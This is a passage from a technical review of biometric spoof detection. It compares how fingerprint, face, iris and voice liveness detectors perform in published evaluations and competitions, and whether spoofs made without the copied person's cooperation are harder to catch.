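If the scores of real fingers and spoofs overlap, no threshold will work well. The experiment by Priesnitz and colleagues had an equal error rate of 15.04%, so even a threshold chosen on the test data to balance the two errors would reject about one in seven real fingers and accept about one in seven attacks. Vurity and colleagues also measured their BPCERs at a threshold set for a fixed APCER. If they set it on the test phone's own images, as is usual, then 38% and 66% are the error rates after recalibration with labelled attacks, which an operator might not have.

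It is unclear whether a new threshold would fix Derm CL. In Challenge 2, it accepted 6.5% of real fingers on the Huawei and 0.12% of spoofs, so it still distinguished them to some extent. In Challenge 1, it accepted 4.7% of bona fide images and 4.8% of attacks on the same phone, which is no better than chance at that threshold. These results are hard to reconcile if Dermalog submitted the same program to both challenges. The organisers did not publish the scores.

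Even the BPCER can be unreliable if the bona fide images come from too few people. With 1,250 bona fide images, as in LivDet 2023, about 12 determine the threshold for a BPCER of 1%, and those 12 might all come from one or two people with unusually dry or worn fingers. In LivDet 2013, moving a single volunteer between the training and test sets sharply changed the share of live fingers rejected. A few images from each of many users therefore give a more reliable estimate than many images of a few colleagues.

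## Face, iris and voice

Researchers have made cooperative and non-cooperative fingerprint spoofs for the same sensor and compared them directly. The main public tests of face and iris detectors group attacks by what the attacker presents, such as a print or a mask, so they provide better evidence about unfamiliar attack types and cameras than about cooperation. One voice competition varied the distance between the speaker and a hidden recorder, which is close to varying the degree of cooperation.

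The attacker's starting material also depends on the trait:

| Trait | What an attacker may have | What researchers usually copy |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Photographs and videos that the person or others have published | Photographs, videos or 3D scans that volunteers sat for |
| Iris | A close photograph of the eye, usually in ordinary light | Infrared images from an iris camera |
| Voice | A covert recording, a phone call or a published video | Sentences that volunteers read aloud for a speech collection |

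A person's cooperation may matter less for a printed or displayed face than for a fingerprint, because a published portrait may be as sharp as a laboratory photograph, while a smudged fingerprint has lost much of the finger's detail. Cooperation probably matters more for a mask, because a volunteer can sit for a 3D scan while an attacker may have only flat photographs. Testing either guess would require cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs made the same way and shown to the same camera.

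### NIST's test of face detectors

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), from the US standards institute NIST, tested 82 programs from 45 developers. The programs were passive, so they judged an existing image or video without asking the user to do anything. The test used about 20,000 attack presentations in nine categories and about 21,000 bona fide ones. NIST kept the images private and did not tell developers which attacks it had chosen, although public sources describe all of those attacks. Afterwards it named only the attack types that several developers could detect well.

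All 82 programs looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion, in which someone tries not to be recognised. The table gives the lowest APCER that any program achieved on still images when its threshold rejected 1% of bona fide images:

| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
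| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Printed or displayed photo | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed or displayed photo, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |

No single program achieved all the results in either column. The impersonation results come from at least four programs, so a buyer who chose one would get a higher APCER than the column shows on some attacks. The zero for silicone masks comes from only 207 images. Even if those images were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

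The large difference for Type 4 is surprising because NIST used the same attacks in both tasks. The program with the 13% result, cyberlink-002, accepted at least 62% of these attacks in the evasion test, where no program had a lower rate. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers design the two functions for different kinds of attack. A face detector's APCER is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which function the testers used.

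In the ordinary photo attacks, the edge of the print or tablet and the presenter's hands were usually visible. When the view excluded them, error rates rose for every program, in some cases by a lot. A visible edge is a good clue that a face is being displayed, but it has nothing to do with how closely that face resembles a live one. If one laboratory's images include the edges and another's don't, that difference could easily hide any effect of where the photographs came from.

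Ngan and colleagues call the people in the images "cooperative" in the standards' sense, meaning that each person faced the camera with a neutral expression. They group the results by attack type, so a print of a volunteer's portrait and a print of a photograph from the web would fall in the same row. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of the copied person's help. It also excluded injection, a different problem in which an attacker bypasses the sensor by feeding a digital image into the software.

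### The Homeland Security tests

NIST ran its programs on stored images, while the US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products with real people at a site in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that 660 people took part in the first of these tests, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), and that staff carried out more than 1,200 attacks. The department chose 15 passive detectors and six active ones, which require the user to perform an action such as blinking or turning the head.

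Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2%, but the worst product's was 88%. The median passive product made no errors on real users, while the worst accepted only 62% of them. Active products accepted between 41% and 94% of real users, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 9% for users aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older users. Error rates for both attacks and real users also varied by phone.

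Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identifies ID R&D as the developer of a passive product that caught every spoof while keeping user errors within the limit on multiple phones.

The follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met the BPCER threshold, but only one met the APCER threshold. That product, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Of the six active products, three met the APCER threshold and two met the BPCER threshold. One active product stopped all attacks but rejected about 6% of real users, just over the 5% limit.

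Most of the passive products thus seem to have been better at letting users in than at keeping attackers out. Stricter thresholds might have helped some of them. The success rate was lower than in RIVTD, but the products differed and the attacks may have been harder, so detectors hadn't necessarily become worse.

These figures are more realistic than results on stored images, but they don't separate the attacks by source material either. They are evidence of how widely products differ on attacks that are new to them, but they don't measure how the error rate changes when a spoof is made without the target's cooperation.

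### Lighting and automatic capture

The error rate on real users depends heavily on how the picture is taken. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on images of 634 volunteers. Each vendor had set its detector to reject about 1% of real users. The volunteers used three phones in up to three situations: a booth with office lighting and staff guidance, the same arrangement in near darkness, and an app that guided the user and took the picture automatically.

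| Situation | Detectors with BPCER below 3% on every phone | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Low light | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

One detector rejected almost nobody in office light on any phone. In low light, it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Pixel 7 and 4% on a Galaxy S22. In a statistical model of all the results, the odds of a wrong rejection were about four times as high in low light as in office light, and about twice as high with automatic capture.

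The automatic-capture result can't be attributed to automatic capture alone, because the lighting in that situation was also warmer and more frontal, and the iPhone app cropped faces differently from the Android apps. The low-light comparison has fewer confounding factors because the staff and booth stayed the same.

Howard and colleagues presented no attacks, so the change in APCER is unknown. A detector that flags every dark image as an attack might catch more spoofs, while one that relies on fine skin texture might catch fewer. If a laboratory photographed cooperative spoofs in good light and non-cooperative ones in a dim room, its results would reflect the difference in lighting as well as the difference between the spoofs.

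### Recent results across face datasets

Academic researchers usually test face spoof detectors by training them on three public datasets and testing them on a fourth. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses MSU-MFSD, Idiap Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. Each dataset takes a turn as the test set. The usual measure is the half total error rate (HTER), the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of real faces rejected.

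Average HTERs from three recent papers range widely:

- *DBCF* (2026), which combines two large pretrained image networks, reports 3.71%.
- *DIME* (2026), which pretrains a network specifically on faces, reports 5.43%. Most general-purpose image networks in the same comparison had error rates between 15% and 17%.
- *DINOFAS* (2026) reports 21.41% for a detector trained only on a dataset of computer-generated faces and attacks made from them.

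The best of these averages are low, but an HTER of 5.43% could mean that a detector accepts 5.43% of attacks and rejects 5.43% of users, or that it accepts 10.86% of attacks and rejects no users. An average over four datasets can also hide a bad result on one. In *DBCF*, one of the two networks used alone had an HTER of 2.67% on CASIA-FASD and 17.14% on Replay-Attack. The version of *DINOFAS* trained on real faces had an HTER of 3.75% on MSU-MFSD and between 7% and 8% on two other datasets, and did worse than competing methods on Replay-Attack.

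The reported HTER also depends on how the threshold is chosen. For the networks it newly evaluated, *DIME* set the threshold on held-out images from the training datasets. This is closer to real use, where nobody has labelled attacks from the new setting. A paper that set its threshold on the test dataset would report a lower HTER for the same detector, so small differences between papers are weak evidence that one detector is better.

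These tests change the people, cameras, lighting and laboratory all at once, but they hardly change the source of the copies. In all four datasets, researchers recorded volunteers and then presented prints or screen displays of those recordings to a camera. The spoofs are therefore cooperative in both training and testing. The datasets are also old. Howard and colleagues date them to between 2011 and 2017 and warn that developers can train on public datasets, which would make later tests on them too easy.

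By contrast, the spoofs in CelebA-Spoof, a large dataset from 2020, are non-cooperative. Its creators made them by copying web photographs of celebrities, who had not provided the photographs for that purpose. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) trains a detector on CelebA-Spoof and tests it on 11 other datasets, including the four above and several with masks.

This design moves from non-cooperative spoofs to mostly cooperative ones, the reverse of the usual concern, but it can't isolate the effect of cooperation because the bona fide images also change, from web photographs of celebrities to recordings of volunteers. A detector trained on CelebA-Spoof could also learn to tell spoofs from real images by recognising the cameras of the dataset's creators, who photographed the spoofs but not the real images. The contactless fingerprint detectors trained on images from mismatched phones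 may have had the same problem.

### Iris attacks that copy nobody

Iris cameras work in near-infrared light, which shows the pattern of a dark iris much better than visible light. A volunteer who looks into an iris camera provides the kind of image the system uses. An ordinary portrait usually has too few pixels across the eye, and may show little of the pattern if the iris is brown. The difference between cooperative and non-cooperative source material could therefore be larger for irises than for faces.

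However, much of the research on iris attacks concerns objects that don't copy any particular person's iris. A textured contact lens covers the wearer's own iris with a printed pattern, usually to prevent recognition. Doll eyes and computer-generated irises have no owner who could help or refuse. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set Iris*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection that includes 42,084 infrared images labelled as attacks. Of these, 17,740 show textured lenses, 14,167 show synthetic irises, 8,415 show paper prints and 1,762 show diseased eyes. Only the paper prints, about one in five of the images, are physical copies of real people's irises.

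The diseased eyes belong to real patients and aren't attacks as the standards define them. Anand and colleagues include them to see how detectors handle unusual images. But a detector is arguably right to accept a patient's eye, even though the test counts this as an error.

The paper uses five large image networks to compare two kinds of unfamiliarity. In the first test, the researchers removed one attack type and its associated bona fide images from training. In the second, they removed one whole dataset, so the training data could still include the same attack type from other datasets.

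Both tests included paper prints. When the training data contained no prints, equal error rates were high, and in some conditions of this test they approached the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed only the prints and live images collected in Warsaw from the training data, keeping other laboratories' prints, two of the networks had equal error rates of 7.27% and 3.10% on the Warsaw images. Training on examples of an attack type from another laboratory therefore seems to help a great deal.

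Almost every network still performed close to chance on one dataset of synthetic irises, with equal error rates typically above 47%, even though training included synthetic irises from another source. Light adaptation to the task had opposite effects in the two tests. It cut one network's error on the Warsaw images from 7.27% to 1.79%, but raised another's error on an unseen attack type from 34.82% to 49.74%, so tuning to known attacks can evidently make a detector worse on unknown ones.

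### LivDet-Iris

The iris branch of LivDet began in 2013. Its best results show how much error rates depend on what entrants have seen before. Figures up to 2017 come from *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), and those for 2020 from *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020).

| Edition and test | BPCER | APCER |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, known types | 1.68% | 5.48% |
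| 2017, known types | 0.59% | 0.94% |
| 2017, unknown types | 23.80% | 3.64% |
| 2020, five attack types | 0.46% | 59.10% |

In the 2017 test with unknown types, both the fakes and the live images could be unfamiliar to the detectors. The best entry's errors were mostly rejections of real users, almost a quarter of whom it turned away. Different entries led the two 2017 tests, so comparing the top results doesn't show how a single detector performed under both conditions.

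In 2020, by contrast, almost all the errors were missed attacks. The organisers added attacks with screens, prosthetic eyes and eyes from dead bodies. According to *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), entrants could train on any data they had, but had never seen the new test images, and some of the five attack types may have been missing from their training. The winner's threshold was also very lenient, with a BPCER of only 0.46%. A stricter one would have caught more attacks, though the two summary figures don't show how many more real users it would have rejected.

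The 2025 edition had more specific aims. The IAPR, an international pattern-recognition association, gives three in its *Competitions* list: to test detectors on attacks whose exact type is not disclosed, to find out whether detectors trained on older data can catch newer textured lenses, and to see how detectors respond to iris images altered by generative models.

Dermalog, which also entered the fingerprint competitions, had the highest accuracy in all four evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*. Its detector was 99.99% accurate on the new lenses. The organisers concluded that current methods are good enough for this attack, but that two other tasks remain difficult:

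- The payment task used attacks that the company PayEye had seen or expected in its own business, including paper printouts, e-book displays and doll eyes.
- The morphing task used images that blend two people's irises. University of Notre Dame's *Biometrics Database Release Agreement* (2025) describes the data as morphed iris images. The task is therefore at the edge of presentation attack detection, since the ISO/IEC series excludes morphed face photographs.

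The lens result is encouraging because it shows that a detector can recognise newer products. It doesn't show how quickly detectors become outdated, and Dermalog may well have trained on recent lenses. Measuring that would require testing the same detector on both old and new lenses, with its training data fixed at a known date.

The result also has little bearing on cooperation, because the lenses do not copy a real person's iris. The payment task is more relevant, since printouts and displays can do so, but it mixes them with doll eyes. LivDet-Iris 2025 thus tested new attack types and a more realistic setting but did not isolate the effect of the copied person's cooperation. It also attracted few entrants, with only Dermalog and about half a dozen university teams taking part. Only Dermalog submitted a complete system for staff to attack in person.

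### Voice and the distance to the recorder

A voice attacker can replay a recording of the target or use it to produce synthetic speech. Replay is closer to fingerprint spoofing, because the attacker must obtain a trace of the real trait and present it to the sensor, here a microphone. A cooperating target can speak directly into a good recorder, but someone recording in secret may have to stay further away, where the speech is fainter and has more room echo. Recording distance is therefore a rough, graded measure of how little the target cooperates.

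ASVspoof 2019, the third edition of a competition in detecting fake speech, included distance in its replay task. The organisers simulated everything from clean recordings of volunteers reading sentences:

1. For a bona fide sample, software calculated how the speech would sound at the verification system's microphone in a particular room.
2. For an attack, it first calculated what a hidden recorder would pick up at a given distance from the speaker.
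3. It then added the effects of a loudspeaker and sent the sound through the simulated room to the verification microphone.

The recorder was 10 to 50 cm from the speaker, 50 to 100 cm away, or more than a metre away. The organisers combined each distance with three levels of loudspeaker quality, which gave nine kinds of attack. This design can therefore separate the effects of distance and loudspeaker quality better than any of the face and iris tests above.

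Loudspeaker quality affected the error rates more than distance did. This makes sense because even a perfect recording made with the speaker's help has to be played through a loudspeaker, which leaves traces in the sound. Cooperation removes only the extra echo and noise of a covert recording. If the result also holds outside the simulation, a detector of loudspeaker traces might work fairly well on both cooperative and covert recordings.

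These results call for caution because the training data contained the same three distance bands and the same loudspeaker levels as the test. The test therefore did not measure how a detector trained only on close recordings would handle distant ones. Distance is also only one part of non-cooperation: every simulated attack started from a volunteer's clean speech, whereas a real covert recording might contain the wrong words, other voices or traffic.

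ASVspoof 2021 tested how well training on the simulation prepared detectors for real replays. Entrants could train only on the 2019 data, but the organisers recorded the new test data in real rooms with real loudspeakers and microphones. The table shows the equal error rates of the best entry in each year and of two simple detectors that the organisers supplied for comparison both times:

| Detector | 2019, simulated replays | 2021, real replays |
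|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.39% | 24.25% |
| First comparison detector | 11.04% | 38.07% |
| Second comparison detector | 13.54% | 39.54% |

The best entry in 2021 had an equal error rate about 60 times that of the best entry in 2019. The rate also roughly tripled for the comparison detectors, which used the same basic methods in both years. An equal error rate uses a threshold chosen on the test data, so thresholds carried over from the simulation could have produced an even worse balance of errors.

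This rise reflects the move from simulated to real replays, in which the rooms, noise, equipment and bona fide speech all changed together. It therefore does not isolate the effect of cooperation, but it does weaken the 2019 finding about distance. Results from detectors that had learned the simulation well were a poor guide to real replays, and distance might matter more or less in a real room. The next edition, ASVspoof 5 in 2024, moved to synthetic and converted speech and had no replay task.

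## Training methods intended to handle unfamiliar attacks

No laboratory can collect every combination of material, sensor and fabrication method, so researchers have looked for methods for training detectors that work on spoofs nobody has collected. Most of these methods target new materials, sensors or datasets, and only a few of the tests include spoofs made from latent prints.

### Synthetic images of in-between materials

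Chugh and Jain's Universal Material Generator produces artificial training images that combine the look of two known materials. The idea is that a new material may look like something in between the ones a developer already has. The generator works on small patches of the print, around the points where ridges end or split:

1. It takes two patches from spoofs in different materials. The first supplies the ridge pattern and the second supplies the texture.
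2. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each patch into a set of features.
3. The generator rescales the first patch's features, x, to have the same mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) as the second patch's features, y. The new value is σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).
4. It averages the rescaled features with the original ones, so that both materials contribute.
5. Another network turns the result back into an image.

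For example, suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the first patch, and a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 in the second. A value of 12 becomes 4 × (12 − 10) / 2 + 16 = 20, and averaging this with the original 12 gives 16.

The developer then trains a detector on both the real and synthetic images. Chugh and Jain also add synthetic images of live fingers, since the detector could otherwise learn to treat traces left by the generator as a sign of a spoof.

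The method was tested on new materials by leaving each of 12 materials out of training in turn. At a BPCER of 0.2%, the synthetic images lowered the average APCER from 24.8% to 8.2%. The same type of detector had an APCER of 2.8% when trained on all 12 materials, so the synthetic images closed about three-quarters of the gap between unknown and known materials. The gain varied by material. The APCER fell from 45.1% to 2.0% for one, from 41.6% to 27.6% for another, and only from 11.8% to 11.4% for a third.

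On LivDet 2017 data, which has three materials for training and three others for testing, the average APCER at a BPCER of 1% fell from 26.7% to 19.3%. The gain may be smaller because three materials give only three pairs to blend, while 11 give 55.

Chugh and Jain also used the generator to prepare a detector for a new sensor. They gave existing live and spoof images the texture of 100 live images from the new sensor, then trained a detector on the resulting images. Across six pairs of LivDet 2017 scanners, the average APCER at a BPCER of 1% fell from 78.8% to 56.8%. The method worked best between two fairly similar scanners. In the four pairs that involved a third scanner, whose images look quite different, the detectors still accepted between 69% and 80% of spoofs.

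A small experiment tested whether training on synthetic blends of two known materials helps a detector catch spoofs made from a physical mixture of them. It used 24 images of eight such spoofs. A detector trained on both materials caught 20 of the images, and after further training on the synthetic blends it caught 23.

The generator can only blend textures already in the collection. A spoof made from a latent print may also have missing ridges or residue from the surface. The generator takes its ridge pattern from an existing spoof image, so it has no step that would add such gaps. Chugh and Jain didn't test any latent-print spoofs. A developer could presumably add some to the images being blended, but would have to collect them first.

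### Training on bona fide samples alone

One-class training uses only bona fide images. The trained model scores how unusual each new image is, and the system rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. In principle this suits non-cooperative spoofs well, because it assumes nothing about how the attacker made them.

Chugh and Jain summarise weaker results for fingerprints. Ding and Ross combined several one-class classifiers and got an equal error rate of 17.6% on LivDet 2011 data. Engelsma and Jain trained networks to distinguish live prints from computer-generated ones, hoping that the same features would also reveal spoofs. At a BPCER of 0.2%, their detector caught 49.8% of spoofs made from 12 materials, none of which were used in training.

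Chugh and Jain's ordinary two-class detector caught 75.2% of spoofs made from materials left out of training at the same BPCER, even without synthetic images. The comparison is rough because the databases differ, and the two-class detector was trained on 11 other materials. But it suggests that training on spoofs helps even when they are made from different materials than the attack.

Chugh and Jain suggest that the result was weak because the networks may have learned to spot noise from the image generator that no physical spoof contains. Another reason is probably that real fingers vary a lot. A detector that must accept dry, dirty and worn fingers has to accept many unusual images, and some spoofs will fall within that range. A new sensor would also make bona fide images look unusual. These experiments tested new materials but not new fabrication methods, so the advantage for non-cooperative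 spoofs remains theoretical.

### Hiding irrelevant information from the detector

Domain generalisation is meant to stop a detector from relying on features that only identify where an image came from. In a common version, the developer trains the detector on several datasets and trains a second network to predict, from the detector's features, which dataset each image belongs to. Training penalises the detector when these predictions are correct. Ideally, the detector's features then separate live fingers from spoofs without revealing the dataset. The same method can hide other information, such as which sensor took the image.

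*Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* uses it to hide the person's identity. Its second network learns to reconstruct the direction of the ridges, which differs from finger to finger. Leaving out a term that groups images by material, the detector's training minimises:

classification error − λ × reconstruction error

The weight λ sets how strongly training favours hiding the ridge directions. The paper's design also applies more layers of processing where the ridges are unclear.

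On LivDet 2021 data, the full network rejected 14.6% of live fingers at the threshold where it accepted 1% of attacks. A version with neither addition rejected 34.4%, and one with only the identity-hiding addition rejected 15.9%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper compares several values of λ on the same data and uses the best one.

This test is useful because the networks learned only from cooperative spoofs, while half of the test spoofs were ScreenSpoof ones. The table gives the APCER at a BPCER of 1% for CFM-Net (the paper's network) and four others. Fingerprint Spoof Buster is the detector Chugh and Jain used, but this test did not use their synthetic images.

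| Network | Green Bit, cooperative | Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog, cooperative | Dermalog, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 37.8% | 76.1% | 57.3% | 87.5% |
| Fingerprint Spoof Buster | 4.4% | 36.0% | 3.2% | 86.6% |
| CFD-PAD | 16.8% | 76.2% | 5.2% | 92.9% |
| PADRD-Net | 12.9% | 17.3% | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| CFM-Net | 2.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 21.3% |

Both kinds of spoof used the same materials, as in the competition, so the difference within each scanner reflects the fabrication method. Every network accepted more ScreenSpoof spoofs than cooperative ones on both scanners. CFM-Net had the lowest APCER in every column, but it accepted about five times as many ScreenSpoof spoofs as cooperative ones on Green Bit and ten times as many on Dermalog. Hiding identity alone did not help with ScreenSpoof spoofs on Dermalog, where the APCER was about 43% with or without it. The improvement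 came from combining it with the extra processing.

Domain generalisation can penalise a detector for using features that help a second network identify which dataset a sample came from. If every training dataset contains only cooperative spoofs, a flaw shared by the spoofs in all of them would not help identify the dataset, so the penalty would not reduce the detector's reliance on it.

These methods also depend on varied training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* lists a half total error rate (HTER) on CASIA-FASD of 10.0% for one domain-generalisation method, SSAN-R, after training on three other datasets, but 30.0% after training on two. The HTER of another, GAC-FAS, rose from 8.2% to 16.9%.

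### Large pretrained models

A developer with few spoofs can also start with a network that has already learned general visual features from a very large image collection, then adjust it with spoof data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* compares 15 such networks on the same four face datasets, training on three and testing on the fourth. On average, the chance that a network scored a random real face higher than a random attack ranged from 76.6% to 96.3%, depending on the network. Guessing would give 50%.

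The best network, a version of DINOv2, was pretrained on images without labels. The paper concludes that this generally works better than pretraining with labels, and the averages support that. But one network pretrained with labels reached 95.5%, ahead of several of the others, so the type of pretraining does not fully determine performance.

The paper then adds simulated print and screen flaws to the best network's training images. The resulting network had an average HTER of 7.6%, slightly worse than GAC-FAS's 6.5%. When trained on only two datasets, however, it had an error of 8.3% on CASIA-FASD, compared with 15.1% for the next-best method. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when spoof data is scarce.

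Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did better still, with three of them averaging HTERs of 3.0%, 3.0% and 1.3%. The most accurate has about 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for the paper's own network, so it would be harder to run on a phone. The paper sets its own network's threshold using the test data, which an operator in a new setting could not do. *DINO-VPT* (2026) argues that detectors built on vision-only models adapt poorly to new conditions because they extract features in a fixed way.

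All of these results come from testing face systems on datasets other than those used for training. The spoofs were all cooperative, so the low error rates are not evidence of how well these methods detect non-cooperative spoofs.

### Added sensing

Better training can't help if the sensor's image doesn't contain a difference between skin and a copy. Additional hardware may be able to record one. Spinoulas, Mirzaalian and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, tested a device with two cameras and several kinds of light:

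- visible and near-infrared light from the front, at several wavelengths
- short-wave infrared light, which skin reflects in a distinctive way that does not depend on skin tone
- a laser, whose speckled pattern on the finger changes as blood moves under the skin
- near-infrared light shone through the finger from behind, which makes the veins look dark

Spinoulas and colleagues stacked the images into a single input for a neural network, which scored each small region and averaged the scores. The main collection had 3,596 bona fide samples and 2,615 attack samples from 58 attack species. They collected a second set with a copy of the device at another site, where they also recorded fingers on an ordinary scanner.

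In a test on familiar attack types at the second site, the device's images gave better results than the ordinary scanner's, except when the network used only the laser or only the light from behind. To test unfamiliar attacks, the researchers held out whole categories of attack from the main collection, and combinations of two or more kinds of light usually beat a single kind. They had no ordinary scanner images from the main collection's site, so the study doesn't show how much the added light helps on unfamiliar attacks.

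Most of the attacks that the best combinations missed belonged to one broad category, whose average brightness already overlapped with that of real fingers. When the researchers trained on the first site and tested on the second, the threshold that balanced the two error rates shifted, probably because the people and the device's settings differed between sites. This shift means that special hardware needs calibration too.

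Spinoulas and colleagues grouped the attacks by properties such as material and transparency, not by whether the maker worked from a finger or a trace. A material should reflect infrared light in much the same way in either case, so this defence may be less sensitive to the fabrication method than one based on ridge texture. Testing that would require both kinds of spoof in the same material. The device is too large for a phone because its cameras sit about 35 cm from the finger.

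### Comparing a finger with its owner's enrolled prints

In verification, the system already has real fingerprints from the person the user claims to be. In *Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection by an approach integrated into the personal verification stage*, Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2025) use these prints to correct an existing detector without retraining it.

Their method relies on the fact that a detector's features contain traces of identity. Across four detectors, between 44% and 96% of bona fide images had another real image of the same finger as their nearest neighbour in feature space. For spoofs, the figure was never above 2.2%. The add-on uses this in four steps:

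1. The detector turns the new image into a list of features.
2. The add-on finds the nearest images among the user's enrolled prints and a reference set of live fingers and spoofs from other people.
3. It records three yes-or-no answers: whether the nearest image is a real one of the same finger, of another of the user's fingers, or of somebody else's finger. It uses a different part of the collection for each answer.
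4. It looks up the combination in a table, which says whether to accept the image, reject it or keep the detector's decision.

The add-on always rejects an image with three noes and accepts one with three yeses. For the other combinations, the developer fills in the table from the reference set. In one example, 85% of the reference images with a certain combination were bona fide, but the detector classified only 65% of them correctly, so the add-on accepts all images with that combination. For another combination, 84.5% were bona fide, but the detector was right 92.8% of the time, so the add-on keeps the detector's decision.

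The table below shows results on LivDet 2021 data before and after the addition. The detectors were trained on that year's official cooperative spoofs. The reference set came from LivDet 2017, and its cooperative spoofs were made from materials absent from the test. MEGVII is the most accurate detector from Challenge 2 in 2021, and PADUnk21 and BSIF use hand-designed features.

| Detector | BPCER | APCER, cooperative | APCER, ScreenSpoof |
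|---|---|---|---|
| MEGVII | 0.05% → 0.24% | 2.72% → 1.75% | 13.62% → 8.98% |
| PADUnk21 | 1.46% → 1.07% | 37.20% → 8.54% | 18.41% → 3.05% |
| BSIF | 4.49% → 1.66% | 19.27% → 10.33% | 53.29% → 23.82% |
| Simple neural network | 9.66% → 7.51% | 13.41% → 7.56% | 82.76% → 61.54% |

The add-on reduced the APCER for every detector, on new materials and on a new fabrication method, but it did not remove the gap between the two methods. MEGVII accepted about five times as many ScreenSpoof spoofs as cooperative ones, both with and without the add-on.

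MEGVII's improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because its BPCER rose. Micheletto and colleagues calculated how each detector would perform without the add-on if its threshold were moved to give the same BPCER as with it. For MEGVII, this would have cut the ScreenSpoof APCER to 10.16%, and the cooperative APCER to 1.42%, which is lower than with the add-on. For BSIF, it would have let in 72.24% of ScreenSpoof spoofs, three times as many as the add-on did. The add-on seems to help weak detectors much more than strong ones.

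The choice of reference set also matters, since the simple network accepted between 60% and 78% of the ScreenSpoof spoofs with other sets. The images all appear to come from Green Bit scanners, so the results may not carry over to the Dermalog scanner, on which most 2021 entries did worse against ScreenSpoof. The method needs existing prints from the user, so it can't protect the first enrolment.

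This approach uses the identity information that CFM-Net's training removes. Both can make sense, since a detector shouldn't memorise the people in its training data, but information about whose finger to expect can help it. Combining them might be difficult, because the add-on would have less information to use if the features no longer distinguished one finger from another.

Researchers have tested both CFM-Net and the add-on against latent-print spoofs without adding such spoofs to the training data. However, both tests used the 2021 ScreenSpoof set, which is most likely semi-cooperative, although the competition's organisers describe the prints as left during regular phone use. The most direct evidence about a defence against clearly non-cooperative spoofs is still the experiment in which Casula and colleagues retrained a simple network with semi-cooperative samples.

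### Hand-designed features or neural networks

The organisers of *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* credited hand-designed detectors with better generalisation than neural networks, largely on the strength of one entry, PADUnk. The average APCERs of the 13 entries in Challenge 2, grouped by type, give little support for a general rule:

| Type of detector | Entries | Green Bit, cooperative | Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog, cooperative | Dermalog, ScreenSpoof |
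|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 2 | 20.6% | 22.5% | 6.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network | 7 | 21.1% | 31.9% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| Hybrid | 4 | 17.4% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 70.1% |

On the Dermalog ScreenSpoof spoofs, the hand-designed detectors' advantage over neural networks was less than three percentage points. The advantage was larger on Green Bit, but Megvii's best neural network, for which Megvii declared no additional data, accepted fewer ScreenSpoof spoofs there than either hand-designed entry. On Dermalog, PADUnk accepted 24.7% of the ScreenSpoof spoofs and Megvii's network accepted 28.7%, but PADUnk's BPCER was about 11 times as high. At the same BPCER, Megvii's network might have accepted fewer spoofs than PADUnk.

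Later results don't settle which type is better. PADUnk's average of APCER and BPCER on the Dermalog ScreenSpoof data was 13.7%. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network* lists three newer neural networks with averages of 2.6%, 7.7% and 9.0%, but three others with averages between 39% and 51%. Developers of the newer networks had an advantage over the competition entrants because they could work with test data that was already public.

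In the 2025 study by Micheletto and colleagues, the hand-designed BSIF detector accepted fewer ScreenSpoof spoofs than the simple neural network but far more than MEGVII. All three were trained on the same official data. Some published baselines are unreliable. For example, the study lists an APCER of 0.41% for Fingerprint Spoof Buster on both cooperative and ScreenSpoof spoofs from the Green Bit scanner, while *Cascade Forgery Mining Network* implies 36% for the ScreenSpoof spoofs at almost the same BPCER.

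In the earlier ScreenSpoof studies, the type of detector that did better on the Green Bit scanner depended on whether the spoofs came from requested prints or everyday marks. Detectors of the same type differ so much that a buyer would learn more from testing the particular detector than from knowing whether its features are hand-designed.

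## Test designs that would measure the gap

None of the experiments and competitions described so far used cooperative, semi-cooperative and non-cooperative copies of the same fingers. Current testing standards don't include this comparison either, although they contain most of the rules needed for it.

### Separate error rates for each kind of spoof

Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the testing part of the 30107 series, testers rate each species of spoof separately. A pooled rate can hide a species that always succeeds, and it depends on how many presentations of each species the testers included.

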